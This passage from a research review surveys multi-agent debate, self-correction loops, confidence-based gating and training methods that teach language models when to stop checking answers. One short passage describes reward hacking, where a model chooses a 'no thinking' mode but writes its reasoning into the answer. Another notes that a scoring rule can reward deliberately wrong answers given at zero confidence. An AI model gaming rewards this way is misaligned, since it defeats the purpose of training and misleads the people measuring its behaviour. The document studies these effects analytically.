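The second failure the paper describes is contextual fragility, in which extra text disrupts reasoning that was going well. In the clearest case, Ministral agents on GSM-Hard abandoned 70.0% of their right answers after reading their peers' responses and corrected only 10.7% of their wrong ones. They also agreed with one another less than they did after self-correction, so conformity cannot explain the loss of right answers.

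Ministral scored 48.3% alone, 31.3% with irrelevant text and 20.7% with real peers. It therefore lost about 17 points when the added text had nothing to do with the question, compared with about 28 when the text came from real peers.

Output limits can make this failure look worse than it is. In an earlier run on MMLU-Hard, agents could write only 350 tokens per answer. Peer text led Ministral to write longer answers, and by the last round 82.2% of them were cut off before stating a result. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, Ministral's deficit against self-correction shrank from 26.3 points to 3.3. The GSM-Hard run kept the 350-token limit, but nearly all its answers were complete, so unfinished answers don't explain the loss on that benchmark.

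### Right answers voted away

In the third failure, consensus collapse, at least one agent has the right answer but the group votes for another. After debate on GSM-Hard, at least one Ministral agent was right on 53.0% of questions, but the vote was right on only 20.7%. This 32.3-point difference was the largest in the main experiments with debate.

A large gap does not prove that debate caused the problem. With Llama on MMLU-Hard, the gap was larger after self-correction (41.7 points) than after debate (24.3 points). Ten varied guesses at a four-option question often include the right answer by luck, and debate narrows the gap partly by making the guesses more alike.

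Stronger evidence is that agents lost right answers during debate. The share of GSM-Hard questions on which at least one Ministral agent was right fell from 57% to 53% during debate but rose to 67% during self-correction. In a third of all attempts, self-correction succeeded and debate failed. In 56% of those attempts, most of the ten agents had been right before the debate began. The accuracy of Ministral's vote fell from 27.7% before debate to 20.7% after it, so stopping after the first round would have used fewer tokens and given better answers.

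### Larger, mixed and reasoning models

A larger model did not solve the problem. With Qwen2.5-32B on GSM-Hard, debate scored 58.6% and self-correction scored 63.0%. No group changed its answer between the second and third rounds, so the last ten calls on each question did not affect the result.

The results were better for the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B. On MMLU-Hard, debate scored 90%, compared with 87% for self-correction and 86% for a vote over the first answers. On GSM-Hard, debate scored 72% and the first vote 73%. With 100 questions per benchmark, neither difference between debate and the first vote is large enough to be persuasive. Agents changed only 2 to 6% of their answers in each round.

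Debates between different models gave inconsistent results. Llama and Ministral agents scored 62% on GSM-Hard when they debated each other, up from 39.3% and 20.7% when each model debated copies of itself. But Qwen and Llama together scored 33.7%, compared with 58.8% for Qwen alone. These results came from single runs of 100 questions, and the paper does not explain why one pairing did so well.

### When debate can recover an outvoted answer

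Zhao and colleagues break down debate's gain over the first vote into what it recovers, discovers and damages. Let v be the share of questions on which the first vote is right, and h the share on which some agent is right but outvoted. If debate recovers a fraction r of the outvoted answers, solves a fraction i of the questions that no agent had right, and spoils a fraction d of the votes that were right, its gain is

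hr + (1 − v − h)i − vd.

Debate can introduce more mistakes than it corrects, as can rewriting after self-critique. Suppose the first vote is right on 80% of questions, and on another 8% the right answer was given but outvoted. If debate corrects 40% of the outvoted cases and 2% of the other wrong votes, but turns 3% of the right votes wrong, accuracy rises by about 1 percentage point. If it turns 5% of the right votes wrong, accuracy falls by about half a point.

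The researchers made copies of a model with slightly altered weights and chose groups whose members tended to be right on different questions, so that debate could recover more correct answers. They report that this improved average accuracy over ordinary debate.

Ordinary debate also did well in their tests. With Qwen3-4B, debates among four agents averaged 74.8% over eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6% for a vote over twenty answers. But 2.5 points of the 3.2-point lead came from one set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and voting 30%. On the other seven sets, debate averaged 78.3% and voting 77.5%. The researchers matched the two methods by number of answers, so the comparison doesn't count the extra text the debaters had to read.

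## Can a system tell which questions deserve a debate or a second look?

A system can only partly tell which questions deserve a debate or a second look. A gate is a rule or small model that decides whether a question gets further checking. A good gate keeps most of debate's benefit while sending only a small share of questions to debate. But current gates mostly detect that an answer may be wrong, not whether debate would correct it. Several gated systems beat a majority vote in their own papers, but those votes were often weak or had a different budget, so there is little evidence yet that gating beats voting with the same budget.

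### When a further check is worth its cost

Let r be the chance that the current answer is wrong and checking would correct it, and d the chance that it is right and checking would spoil it. If a right answer has value v and the check costs c, checking is worthwhile when

(r − d)v > c.

A gate might predict that a question is hard, that the current answer is wrong, or that checking would correct it. Only the last is r. The system may already have answered a hard question correctly, in which case a debate can only make the answer wrong. A wrong answer may come from a gap in knowledge that all the debaters share, in which case the debate uses tokens and changes nothing. Difficulty is still a useful hint, since Wunderlich and colleagues found larger gains on harder questions.

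Suppose an answer takes 300 tokens and a debate takes 2,500 more. A gate that sends 20% of questions to debate brings the average to 300 + 0.2 × 2,500 = 800 tokens, compared with 2,800 for debating every question. Which questions the gate sends affects accuracy but not average token use. In the table, 800 of the 1,000 first answers are right, and debating every question would correct 60 wrong answers and make 30 right ones wrong.

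| Gate | Debates | Corrected | Spoiled | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never debate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80.0% | 300 |
| Always debate | 1,000 | 60 | 30 | 83.0% | 2,800 |
| Random 20% | 200 | 12 | 6 | 80.6% | 800 |
| Imperfect gate | 200 | 40 | 10 | 83.0% | 800 |
| Every wrong answer | 200 | 60 | 0 | 86.0% | 800 |
| Every correctable answer | 60 | 60 | 0 | 86.0% | 450 |

A missed error uses no extra tokens but leaves a wrong answer in place. A false alarm uses 2,500 tokens and may turn a right answer into a wrong one. The imperfect gate misses 20 correctable errors and allows 10 harmful debates, yet it is as accurate as debating everything. It uses about 17,000 extra tokens for each right answer it adds, compared with 83,000 for debating everything. A perfect error detector loses no accuracy, but it runs 140 debates on answers that debate cannot fix.

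The gate's own cost also counts. If it needs three samples instead of one, every question takes 600 more tokens before any debate starts.

Gated debate needs two comparisons with voting. One uses the same 800 tokens to sample two or three independent answers to every question. The other keeps the gate but replaces each debate with about eight more samples. Without the second comparison, an experiment cannot show whether the gain came from debating or just from using more tokens on the right questions.

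### What the gates measure

The simplest signal is a model's stated confidence, but it works badly. In *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek V4 Flash state its confidence on 100 reasoning questions. They tried thresholds from 60% to 90%, and every first answer passed even the highest, so the model never checked any of its answers.

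Token probabilities work better. *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer and starts a debate if the average is below a threshold. If these probabilities are unavailable, it uses the model's stated confidence instead. LASE, the system in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, uses only the tokens of the final result, and requests help if any of them had a low probability or if the model's probabilities were spread over many alternatives. In 2,000 answers to MATH-500 problems, 85.5% were right when the least likely of these tokens had a probability of at least 0.99, compared with 50.9% when it was below 0.5. Low probabilities therefore help identify wrong answers, but about half of the least confident answers did not need correcting.

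Another signal is agreement between answers. *HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has two different models answer each question and stops if they agree. If they disagree, the models debate, and if the debate fails, more agents vote.

*iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) uses the wording of a short self-critique to decide whether a question needs a debate. In a single call, the model answers, argues for an alternative and rates its confidence in both. A program then extracts 41 features, such as sentence complexity and the number of hedging words, and a small neural network turns them into a score. If the score is below 0.7, the system starts a debate. The researchers trained the network on two datasets that they did not use for testing.

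Fan and colleagues want the gate to find errors that debate can correct, but their training labels record only whether the first answer was right, not whether debate corrected a wrong one. The training penalizes confident mistakes and rewards attention to signs of hesitation, on the theory that hesitant errors are easier to correct.

### Comparing gated debate with voting

The table shows each system's results alongside the closest voting baseline in its paper. Where results cover several models or datasets, the figures are unweighted averages. In the HCP-MAD row, the single-answer and voting figures are from the better of its two models.

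| System and test | One answer | Vote | Gated system | Cost of vote | Cost of gated system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMAD, six datasets | 81.1% | 82.2% | 86.4% | 7,600 tokens | 2,100 tokens |
| Debate Only When Necessary, MuSR (stories) | 52.8% | 53.1% | 54.7% | 9 calls | 1.4 calls |
| Debate Only When Necessary, StrategyQA | 75.1% | 74.8% | 76.1% | 9 calls | 2.3 calls |
| HCP-MAD, six datasets | 76.5% | 78.1% | 82.5% | 1,400 tokens | 2,100 tokens |
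| LASE, MATH-500 | 80.0% | 86.4% | 87.2% | 5,200 tokens | 1,100 tokens |

iMAD reports the strongest evidence that a system can tell which questions deserve a debate. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it beat a five-sample vote on all six datasets while using 24 to 37% as many input and output tokens. Its gate sent about 11% of questions to debate, including 66% of those where debate would have corrected a wrong answer and only 19% of those where debate would have made a right answer wrong.

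However, the voting baseline may have been too weak. The default temperature in the experiments was zero, at which repeated answers barely differ, so a vote can change little. The GSM8K results also look unusual. A single answer was right only 71.3% of the time, whereas the same model scored 88.4% on reworded GSM8K problems in the LASE experiments. GSM8K accounts for most of iMAD's lead over debating every question. On the other five datasets, its lead averaged 0.4 points, so the gate mainly saved tokens.

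Fan and colleagues also report that up to 95.9% of the gate's decisions were beneficial. That figure comes from a set of image questions on which debate would have corrected only 4.9% of answers, so a gate that never started a debate would have scored 95.1% by the same definition.

Eo and colleagues also set the temperature to zero, including for their nine-sample vote, which did slightly worse than a single answer on StrategyQA. Not all of their gains came from debate. With Llama-3.3-70B on the 229 StrategyQA questions, the gated system got five more right than a single answer. It averaged 1.07 calls per question, and each debate adds five calls, so it debated only about three questions. At least two of the five extra correct answers must therefore have come from differences between the first answers. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, gated debate got one more question right than a single answer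 and used two and a half times as many calls.

In a comparison with nearly equal token use, five runs of LASE followed by a vote scored 88.0% on MATH-500 with 5,400 tokens, and an ordinary vote over seven answers scored 86.4% with 5,200. The difference is eight problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. LASE also uses an unusual form of debate, in which one agent criticizes the answer and the first model revises it, then other agents offer hints if the model's confidence is still low. The gain may come from this procedure as well as the gate.

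Sending more questions for help raised accuracy only slightly. With GPT-4.1-mini, changing the threshold raised the share of questions sent from about 21% to 43% and the average length from 1,800 to 3,100 tokens, while accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.1%. The gate also misses errors the model makes with high confidence. The paper argues that debate would rarely fix these, because the other agents are copies of the same model and share its blind spots, but it gives no figures for this.

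HCP-MAD beats voting by a large margin, but the vote it was compared with used only one model and about two thirds as many tokens. When Liu and colleagues built HCP-MAD from copies of one model, its accuracy on MMLU fell from 86.3% to 82.8%, almost the same as the 82.6% that Qwen2.5-32B reached by voting. Most of the gain on MMLU therefore came from mixing models, and a vote can also mix models. They did not test a vote across both models that used as many tokens as HCP-MAD.

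Agreement between the two models was a good reason to skip the debate. They agreed on 80% of the MMLU questions, and 92% of those answers were right. Debating these questions doubled the token count and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. But the wrong answers they agreed on made up nearly half of the system's remaining errors, and the gate cannot detect them.

One of their tests comes close to keeping the gate and replacing the debate with a vote. When the two models disagreed, the system went straight to a vote among additional agents, some of which could read the first answers. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points on MMLU but rose by 0.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, which is one question out of 198. The token counts are hard to interpret because the MMLU average of 6,609 implies about 29,000 tokens per disputed question, while questions that went through both debate and a vote in the full system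 averaged only 6,736.

### Where debate is safe and where it is useful

*Statistical Scouting* tested how much a gate could gain and how much of that gain simple signals could deliver. It ran Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B on 300 questions that each required combining two to four facts. Each model answered the questions by three methods: a single answer, a vote over three samples, and a debate of seven calls. All three methods had the same limit of 960 output tokens.

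Choosing the best method for each question would have raised Llama's accuracy from 43.7% to 57.7% and Ministral's from 49.0% to 62.7%. But this requires knowing the right answers, and these figures overstate what a real selection rule could achieve because the methods sometimes succeeded by luck. A practical rule, which started a debate only when all three sampled answers differed, beat the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but both 95% intervals include zero.

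The results for Llama show why the rule gained so little.

| Three samples | Questions | Vote right | Debate corrected | Debate spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 127 | 52% | 17 | 18 |
| Two agreed | 99 | 43% | 14 | 17 |
| All differed | 74 | 16% | 16 | 2 |

Debate did little damage when all three answers differed, but 31 of its 47 corrections came from the other questions. On those questions, debate spoiled slightly more answers than it corrected, and the votes gave no way to tell the two groups apart. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* reports in its abstract that 66% of useful debates followed a unanimous wrong vote, but that figure includes questions on which only two samples agreed. Unanimous votes preceded 17 of the 47 corrections, or 36%.

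Debate did little harm after a three-way split, mainly because the vote was right on only about 12 of those 74 questions. Debate changed two of those right answers to wrong ones. When two samples agreed, it did so for 17 of about 43 right answers, or 40%. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small models as judges, found a similar rate among three agents that initially disagreed. Wrong arguments swayed the correct agent in 35 to 40% of cases.

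The comparison also gave debate an advantage. Llama's three votes together contained a median of only 26 written tokens, so the model hardly reasoned before answering, while a debate contained 518. Some of the gain from debating three-way splits may come from the extra room to reason. The paper also seems to underestimate the cost of its rule, which it puts at $16.19 for 10,000 questions. Voting on every question costs $13.26 and debating every question costs $31.94, so voting on all of them and debating a quarter should cost about $21. That amount would pay for nearly five samples per question, which the study did not test.

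The researchers tested whether self-critique could identify the unanimous votes that were wrong. They prompted Llama to give one reason its answer might be wrong, then decide whether to keep the answer. Llama changed its answer on all 127 questions, including the 66 it had answered correctly, so the critique couldn't show which questions needed a second look. The prompt may have caused this by asking only for a reason against the answer.

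In other tasks, confidence was a better guide to which cases to debate. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) describes a system that classifies how parts of an argument relate to one another. Debating every case improved 249 classifications and made 236 worse. When the model's first choice led by a wide margin, 62% of the changes were for the worse, but in the least certain cases debate improved more classifications than it worsened. The system limited debate to the least certain 14% of cases.

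A gate can also skip debates that would have helped. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) covers 6,525 debates on MMLU-Pro questions, each among three copies of a model. Always returning the majority answer from before the debate would have kept 251 right answers that debate spoiled but lost 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 points. Leaving token use aside, skipping every debate would be better only if spoiling a right answer did more than 3.2 times as much harm as missing a correction. Each debate used nine more model calls than the initial vote, so sampling more answers without debate might also have produced some of the 804 corrections.

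Li and colleagues then trained a gate to cancel debates that seemed likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one. When they tuned it to maximize corrections minus losses and tested it on models left out of its training, it never canceled a debate. A simpler rule restored the first answer if the majority changed after one round. In a separate set of 1,255 debates, this rule gained 25 right answers on four models that often lost right answers, but lost seven on the others. Early disagreement often came before both losses and corrections.

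### A critique that can stop the loop

Yu and colleagues use the critique to decide whether to continue. After each answer, the model either confirms it, which ends the loop, or proposes a revision. The loop allows at most three calls. On 100 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it averaged 1,061 tokens. Yu and colleagues describe this as a 60% cut from the worst case of 2,676 tokens.

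That worst case is an estimate, three times the length of a single answer, rather than a measurement of a loop that always ran to the end. The loop used 19% more tokens than a single answer and scored 76%, compared with 81% for the single answer. With 100 questions, the difference could be chance. On a larger set of 500, the loop scored 74.0% and a single answer 73.8%.

The larger set also shows how well the critique recognized errors.

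| Critique's decision | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | 68% | 16% |
| Revise | 6% | 10% |

The model's first answer was wrong on 26% of questions. Its critique missed more than half of those errors, confirming wrong answers on 16% of all questions. Confirmed answers were right 81% of the time, compared with 74% for all first answers. Most of the answers the model chose to revise were wrong, so it could detect some errors, but the full loop got only one more question right than a single answer did.

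The results on mathematics were much better. The loop raised accuracy from 93.6% to 97.8% on GSM8K and from 26.2% to 40.4% on MATH. If the paper's figures hold up, the loop also beat a vote over three answers, which scored 96.8% and 35.6% and used more tokens on both benchmarks. However, one table in the paper lists about 1,050 tokens per question for the loop on every benchmark, while the detailed results give 2,271 on MATH.

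The low starting score on MATH raises doubts about that result. In the same study, Qwen2.5-72B solved only 31.6% of the MATH problems with one answer, whereas Mirzaei measured 66.7% on MATH-500 for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Many right answers may have been in a format the scoring program did not recognize, and a second pass could fix the format without correcting any mathematics. Even a vote over two answers, which cannot settle a disagreement, scored 6.2 points higher on MATH than a single answer.

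## Can a model be trained to check only when checking helps?

Training can help a model decide when to stop checking, but its decisions are still unreliable. In the most detailed study, a small model learned to judge its own answers and matched a ten-sample vote on mathematics with about half the tokens, but it stopped early on a wrong answer for 30% of the questions. Training can instead shift the computation for critique or debate from every future answer to a single training run, though the evidence for this comes from small experiments or lacks a key comparison.

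### Rewarding right answers and honest confidence

A gate outside the model can use only the signals the model gives, but reinforcement learning can improve those signals. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each training question and a program scores them. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a sound solution, so the model has no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also had the model state its confidence c, from 0 to 1. Their method, RLCR, gives the reward

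y − (c − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, and it is then p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. With a logarithmic penalty for misplaced confidence, however, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence has a higher expected reward than an honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

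Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, some with the necessary evidence removed. The model answered 62.1% of questions correctly with RLCR and 63.0% when trained on correctness alone. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with correctness training. On six unfamiliar datasets, the error was 0.21 with RLCR, 0.46 with correctness training and 0.40 without either, so the improvement carried over only in part.

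A stopping rule needs right answers to receive higher confidence than wrong ones, and calibration alone does not guarantee this. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot show which answers are wrong. One measure of this ability is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On HotpotQA, RLCR scored 0.69, while the average probability of the answer's tokens, which requires no confidence training, scored 0.72. On the unfamiliar datasets, RLCR scored 0.68 and the average token probability scored 0.60.

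In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain why training can improve calibration without improving this ranking. Before training, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of answers. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence levels a model states, so a model that almost never states 20% gets little feedback on when 20% would have earned a higher reward. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell but its ranking did not improve.

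To fix this, they first fine-tune the model on varied confidence levels. They sample 50 answers to each question and set the target confidence for each answer to the average of the share that were right and that answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 60% of the time, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. They report that this step improved calibration and ranking with five reinforcement learning methods, while accuracy stayed about the same.

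### How a length penalty can remove useful checks

Researchers often add a reward for short answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a version in which a right answer of L tokens gets a reward of 1 − γL, where γ is the penalty per token, and a wrong answer gets zero.

Suppose an answer takes 1,000 tokens and is right 80% of the time, and a 500-token check would raise this to 83%. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the penalty subtracts 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, the expected reward is 0.70 without the check and 0.68 with it, so training removes a check that improves accuracy. If the penalty subtracts only 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, the expected rewards are 0.78 and 0.80, so training keeps the check. How well the penalty works therefore depends on how much it subtracts per token.

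GRPO complicates this further because it subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the spread of the rewards. When every answer in a group is right, the rewards differ only through length. The differences and the spread are then both proportional to γ, so γ cancels. Lowering γ therefore does not reduce the pressure for short answers on those questions, even if the model gets them right only because it checks.

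*Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding a length penalty often lowers accuracy, partly because the penalty is not adjusted to the question's difficulty. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) found that accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) instead adjusts a penalty on reflection to each problem's complexity, after finding that wrong solutions contain too much of it. This does not prove that reflection causes errors, since a model may reflect more because it is failing to solve the problem.

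### How SVR decides when to stop

Chen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *SVR* (Self-Verifying Refinement), trained a model to use its own judgement to decide when to stop making new attempts. At each turn the model writes its reasoning, an answer, a verdict (correct, incorrect or unsure) and a confidence from 0 to 1. The system returns the answer if the text is complete, the verdict is "correct" and the confidence is at least 0.85. Otherwise the model tries again, up to ten turns in all.

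Each new prompt contains the question, a shortened copy of the last attempt, and the model's own verdict and confidence. If the verdict was "correct" but the confidence was too low, the prompt also includes an instruction to rework the step most likely to be wrong. After any other verdict, the instruction is to find the error and write a new solution. The prompt leaves out all attempts before the last one, so it does not keep growing.

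During training, every series runs for exactly three turns, because a model that judges badly at first would otherwise stop too soon and never be trained on the results of another turn. The reward is an average over the three turns and includes no penalty for taking another turn.

The model earns between 0.5 and 1 for a right answer, with less for longer text, and nothing for a wrong one. From the second turn on, it also earns 0.3 for fixing a wrong answer or keeping a right one. It loses 0.3 for staying wrong and 0.8 for turning a right answer into a wrong one. These second-turn rewards and penalties build the fix rate and break rate into training.

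The rest mostly rewards judgement. The model earns 0.5 × [1 − (c − y)²] for accurate confidence, plus 0.3c for calling a right answer correct and 0.2 for calling a wrong one incorrect. It loses 0.8c for calling a wrong answer correct, because that mistake can end the attempt.

With these extra terms, stating its true chance of being right no longer maximizes the model's reward. If the model gives the verdict "correct" and the answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is 2.1p − 0.8, limited to between 0 and 1. This is 0.88 for an 80% chance and 0.46 for a 60% chance. The reward pushes confidence away from the middle, which suits a stopping rule but makes the number misleading as a probability. The threshold of 0.85 corresponds to a true chance of about 79%.

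### SVR compared with fixed stopping points and voting

Chen, Lin and Wang tested Qwen3.5-2B on seven mathematics benchmarks. Always returning the first answer gave an average accuracy of 44.9%. Always returning the second gave 40.5%, and always returning the tenth gave 45.0%, the best result for any fixed turn. With its own stopping rule, the model reached 56.3% in an average of 2.99 turns.

The difference comes from keeping right answers once the model has found them. On GSM8K, the model gave a right answer in at least one of ten turns on 92.5% of questions, but its tenth answer was right on only 73.6%. A vote over the model's own ten answers might also have recovered many of the right answers it dropped, but the researchers did not test this.

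They did compare SVR with votes over independent answers from a model trained by ordinary GRPO.

| Method | Answers per question | Tokens read and written | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over three | 3 | 5,360 | 50.4% |
| Vote over five | 5 | 8,800 | 52.9% |
| Vote over ten | 10 | 17,500 | 56.4% |
| SVR | 2.99 | 8,560 | 56.3% |

SVR matched the ten-sample vote with about half the tokens and beat the five-sample vote by 3.4 points with nearly the same number of tokens. However, its turns have to run in sequence.

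The 3.4-point lead over the five-sample vote is probably an overestimate. The researchers tried ten confidence thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and the one they used for their main results scored 2.1 points above the next best. The average over all ten was 53.7%. These differences look largely like noise. At temperature zero, raising the threshold should never increase the share of questions stopped early, but that share rose from 84.8% at 0.50 to 86.7% at 0.65. Two more training runs at the chosen threshold scored 55.1% and 55.5%. These results suggest a lead of roughly one to three points.

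The voting model was also less accurate on single answers, getting 42.7% right compared with 47.1% for a version of SVR trained to answer in one turn. A vote over answers from that version would be a stronger baseline.

Stopping too early remains SVR's main weakness. On 29.9% of questions, the model stopped before the limit with a wrong answer, and these cases made up about two thirds of its errors. The rate was 53.3% on MinervaMath but only 5.8% on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target and can check the result with simple arithmetic. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.82 on Countdown, 0.54 on MinervaMath and 0.51 on GSM8K, where confidence was almost useless for telling them apart.

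Too little confidence can hurt accuracy even more. When the researchers removed the reward for confidently accepting right answers, the model's average number of turns on GSM8K rose from 1.12 to 5.75, and its accuracy fell from 81.3% to 48.6%. But removing every reward for judgement lowered the overall average by only 3.5 points, less than the spread between thresholds. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for stopping at a chosen turn than for this particular set of rewards.

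All seven benchmarks are mathematical, and a program can check every answer. The researchers trained three separate models, one each for Countdown, GSM8K and competition mathematics. They did not test whether one model could learn to stop across all three, or whether the skill carries over to code, factual questions or writing. It may not, since RLCR was less well calibrated on unfamiliar datasets. The average gives equal weight to each benchmark, so one of the 30 problems in AIME 2026 moves it by almost half a point.

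### Training only on verification

Training a model to judge answers can also change how it solves problems. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of training on the same mathematics questions. One rewarded the model for solving problems. The other rewarded it only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in each batch. The table shows averages across six benchmarks.

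| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to verify | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The 7B model trained to verify was almost as accurate on average with about a quarter of the written tokens, so it could produce nearly four answers and take a vote for the same number of tokens. The differences on individual benchmarks were larger. It was 3.8 points better on MATH-500 but 6.4 points worse on AIME 2025.

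Part of the gap in length may exist because training to solve problems makes solutions longer. The table compares two trained models, so it cannot separate this effect from any shortening caused by training to verify.

Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to verify solutions. This held for the smaller models when they judged another model's solutions. The 1.5B model's judgements were right 45.6% of the time before training, 46.0% after training to solve and 62.3% after training to verify. But at 7B the figures were 64.5%, 68.8% and 69.5%, so training to solve gave most of the benefit of training to verify. The researchers also report that combining both kinds of training worked better than training to solve alone.

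### Answering directly or thinking first

A model can also decide before it starts whether a question needs a chain of thought. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) describes training a model to begin each response with a control token that means either "think" or "do not think". The model first learns both formats from examples, and then reinforcement learning rewards it for correct answers and for short ones. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) treats this decision as a harder version of early stopping, because the model has no reasoning yet to base it on.

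*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to think first or answer directly, depending on the difficulty of the question. On mathematics benchmarks, the trained model used 46.2% fewer tokens than the original, which always thought first, and its average accuracy rose by 4.1%. The original model had not had the extra reinforcement learning, so the rise in accuracy may come from the training rather than from the choice of mode.

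Such training can also lead to reward hacking, where a model earns a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. For example, it can choose the direct mode and then write its reasoning in the answer. Token counts for each mode are therefore better evidence of how much a model reasons than the share of questions on which it chooses the direct mode.

### Reading correctness from the model's internal state

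Another option is to leave the model unchanged and train a small probe on its internal state. The probe ends the chain of reasoning when it predicts that more reasoning will not help. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls a method prefix-preserving if it leaves the text before the stopping point unchanged. The loss from stopping early is then easy to measure, because the stopped chain is the beginning of the full one.

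*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) compared such a probe with giving every question the same fixed budget and with LearnStop, a rule that learns from trial answers collected along the way. On MATH-500, the probe saved 14.1% of tokens, hardly more than the fixed budget's 13.7%, while LearnStop saved 25.2%. On MMLU-Pro, the probe saved less than either alternative.

The ranking changes when the compute used for trial answers is included. The figures above assume that the system can branch off for a trial answer without rereading the chain. If rereading a token takes a quarter as much compute as writing one, LearnStop's tr4ial answers at 14 checkpoints cancel out their savings. The probe still saves 9.5% on MATH-500, compared with 7.1% for the fixed budget. This was a simple probe on one model, and a better probe might save more.

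Probes may partly measure how hard the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, once a question's difficulty was known, the model's internal state early in the reasoning added little to predictions of which questions it would answer correctly. The early state could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question. An early reading may therefore be more useful for choosing which of several chains to keep, as STEP does, than for deciding which questions need more work. The study used looped models, which pass the text through the same layers repeatedly, so other models may behave differently.

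A probe can work as a stopping rule without recognizing right answers. The probe in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* learns to predict whether the current answer will match the model's final answer. It can then stop on a wrong answer that the model would never have corrected, which saves tokens without lowering accuracy.

Output probabilities can also work well on easy questions. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cites HALT-CoT, a method that stops reasoning once the model's probabilities settle on one answer. On GSM8K, it used 15 to 30% fewer tokens and kept accuracy within about 0.4 points of the full chain.

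### Paying for critique during training

Critique can take less compute if a model learns from it once instead of writing it for every user. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) used critiques to give a model more detailed feedback than one reward for a whole answer. The single reward in ordinary GRPO doesn't identify which step went wrong, and if every answer in a group is wrong, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

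Self-distillation is meant to fill this gap. The model rereads its own answer with the correct solution in the prompt, and training discourages the tokens that become less likely. The researchers found that this training signal was hardly stronger at errors than elsewhere. The signal became concentrated around the errors when the model first wrote a critique comparing its answer with the correct solution, then reread the answer with that critique in the prompt.

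They trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct for 100 steps on 320 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The training puzzles had four to eight characters, and the table shows accuracy on puzzles with nine to eleven.

| Training method | Accuracy on larger puzzles |
|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward only | 50.9% |
| Self-distillation with the correct solution | 56.7% |
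| The same, with the model's own critiques | 59.3% |
| The same, with critiques by GPT-5 mini | 60.6% |

The model's own critiques added 2.6 points, or about eight of the 300 test puzzles, so the gain is uncertain. On puzzles of the familiar size, all three versions of self-distillation were between 73.5% and 75.4% accurate.

These critiques took only 6% of each 219-second training step, or about 22 minutes over the whole run. The model critiqued about 18 of the 128 answers it wrote per step, and the critiques averaged 175 tokens. Critiques from GPT-5 mini took about a fifth of the step time, mostly spent waiting for the outside service.

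Some of the extra computation may return when the model answers questions. In a separate analysis, strong critiques by GPT-5.2 made words such as "wait" or "but" the most likely next word at 9 to 24% of the positions examined after an error, compared with 5 to 8% elsewhere. Training on this signal may teach the model to check itself more often and write longer answers. The method also needs problems with known solutions, because the critic always sees the correct one, so it does not show that a model can find its errors unaided.

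### Distilling a debate into one model

The same approach can turn debates into training data. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a large model debate each problem. They trained smaller models on the reasoning that reached the right answer, prioritizing cases where an agent had corrected an earlier mistake. In one version, the smaller model imitated the reasoning directly. Another version, which gave the most consistent gains, used a process reward model to score the smaller model's steps during reinforcement learning.

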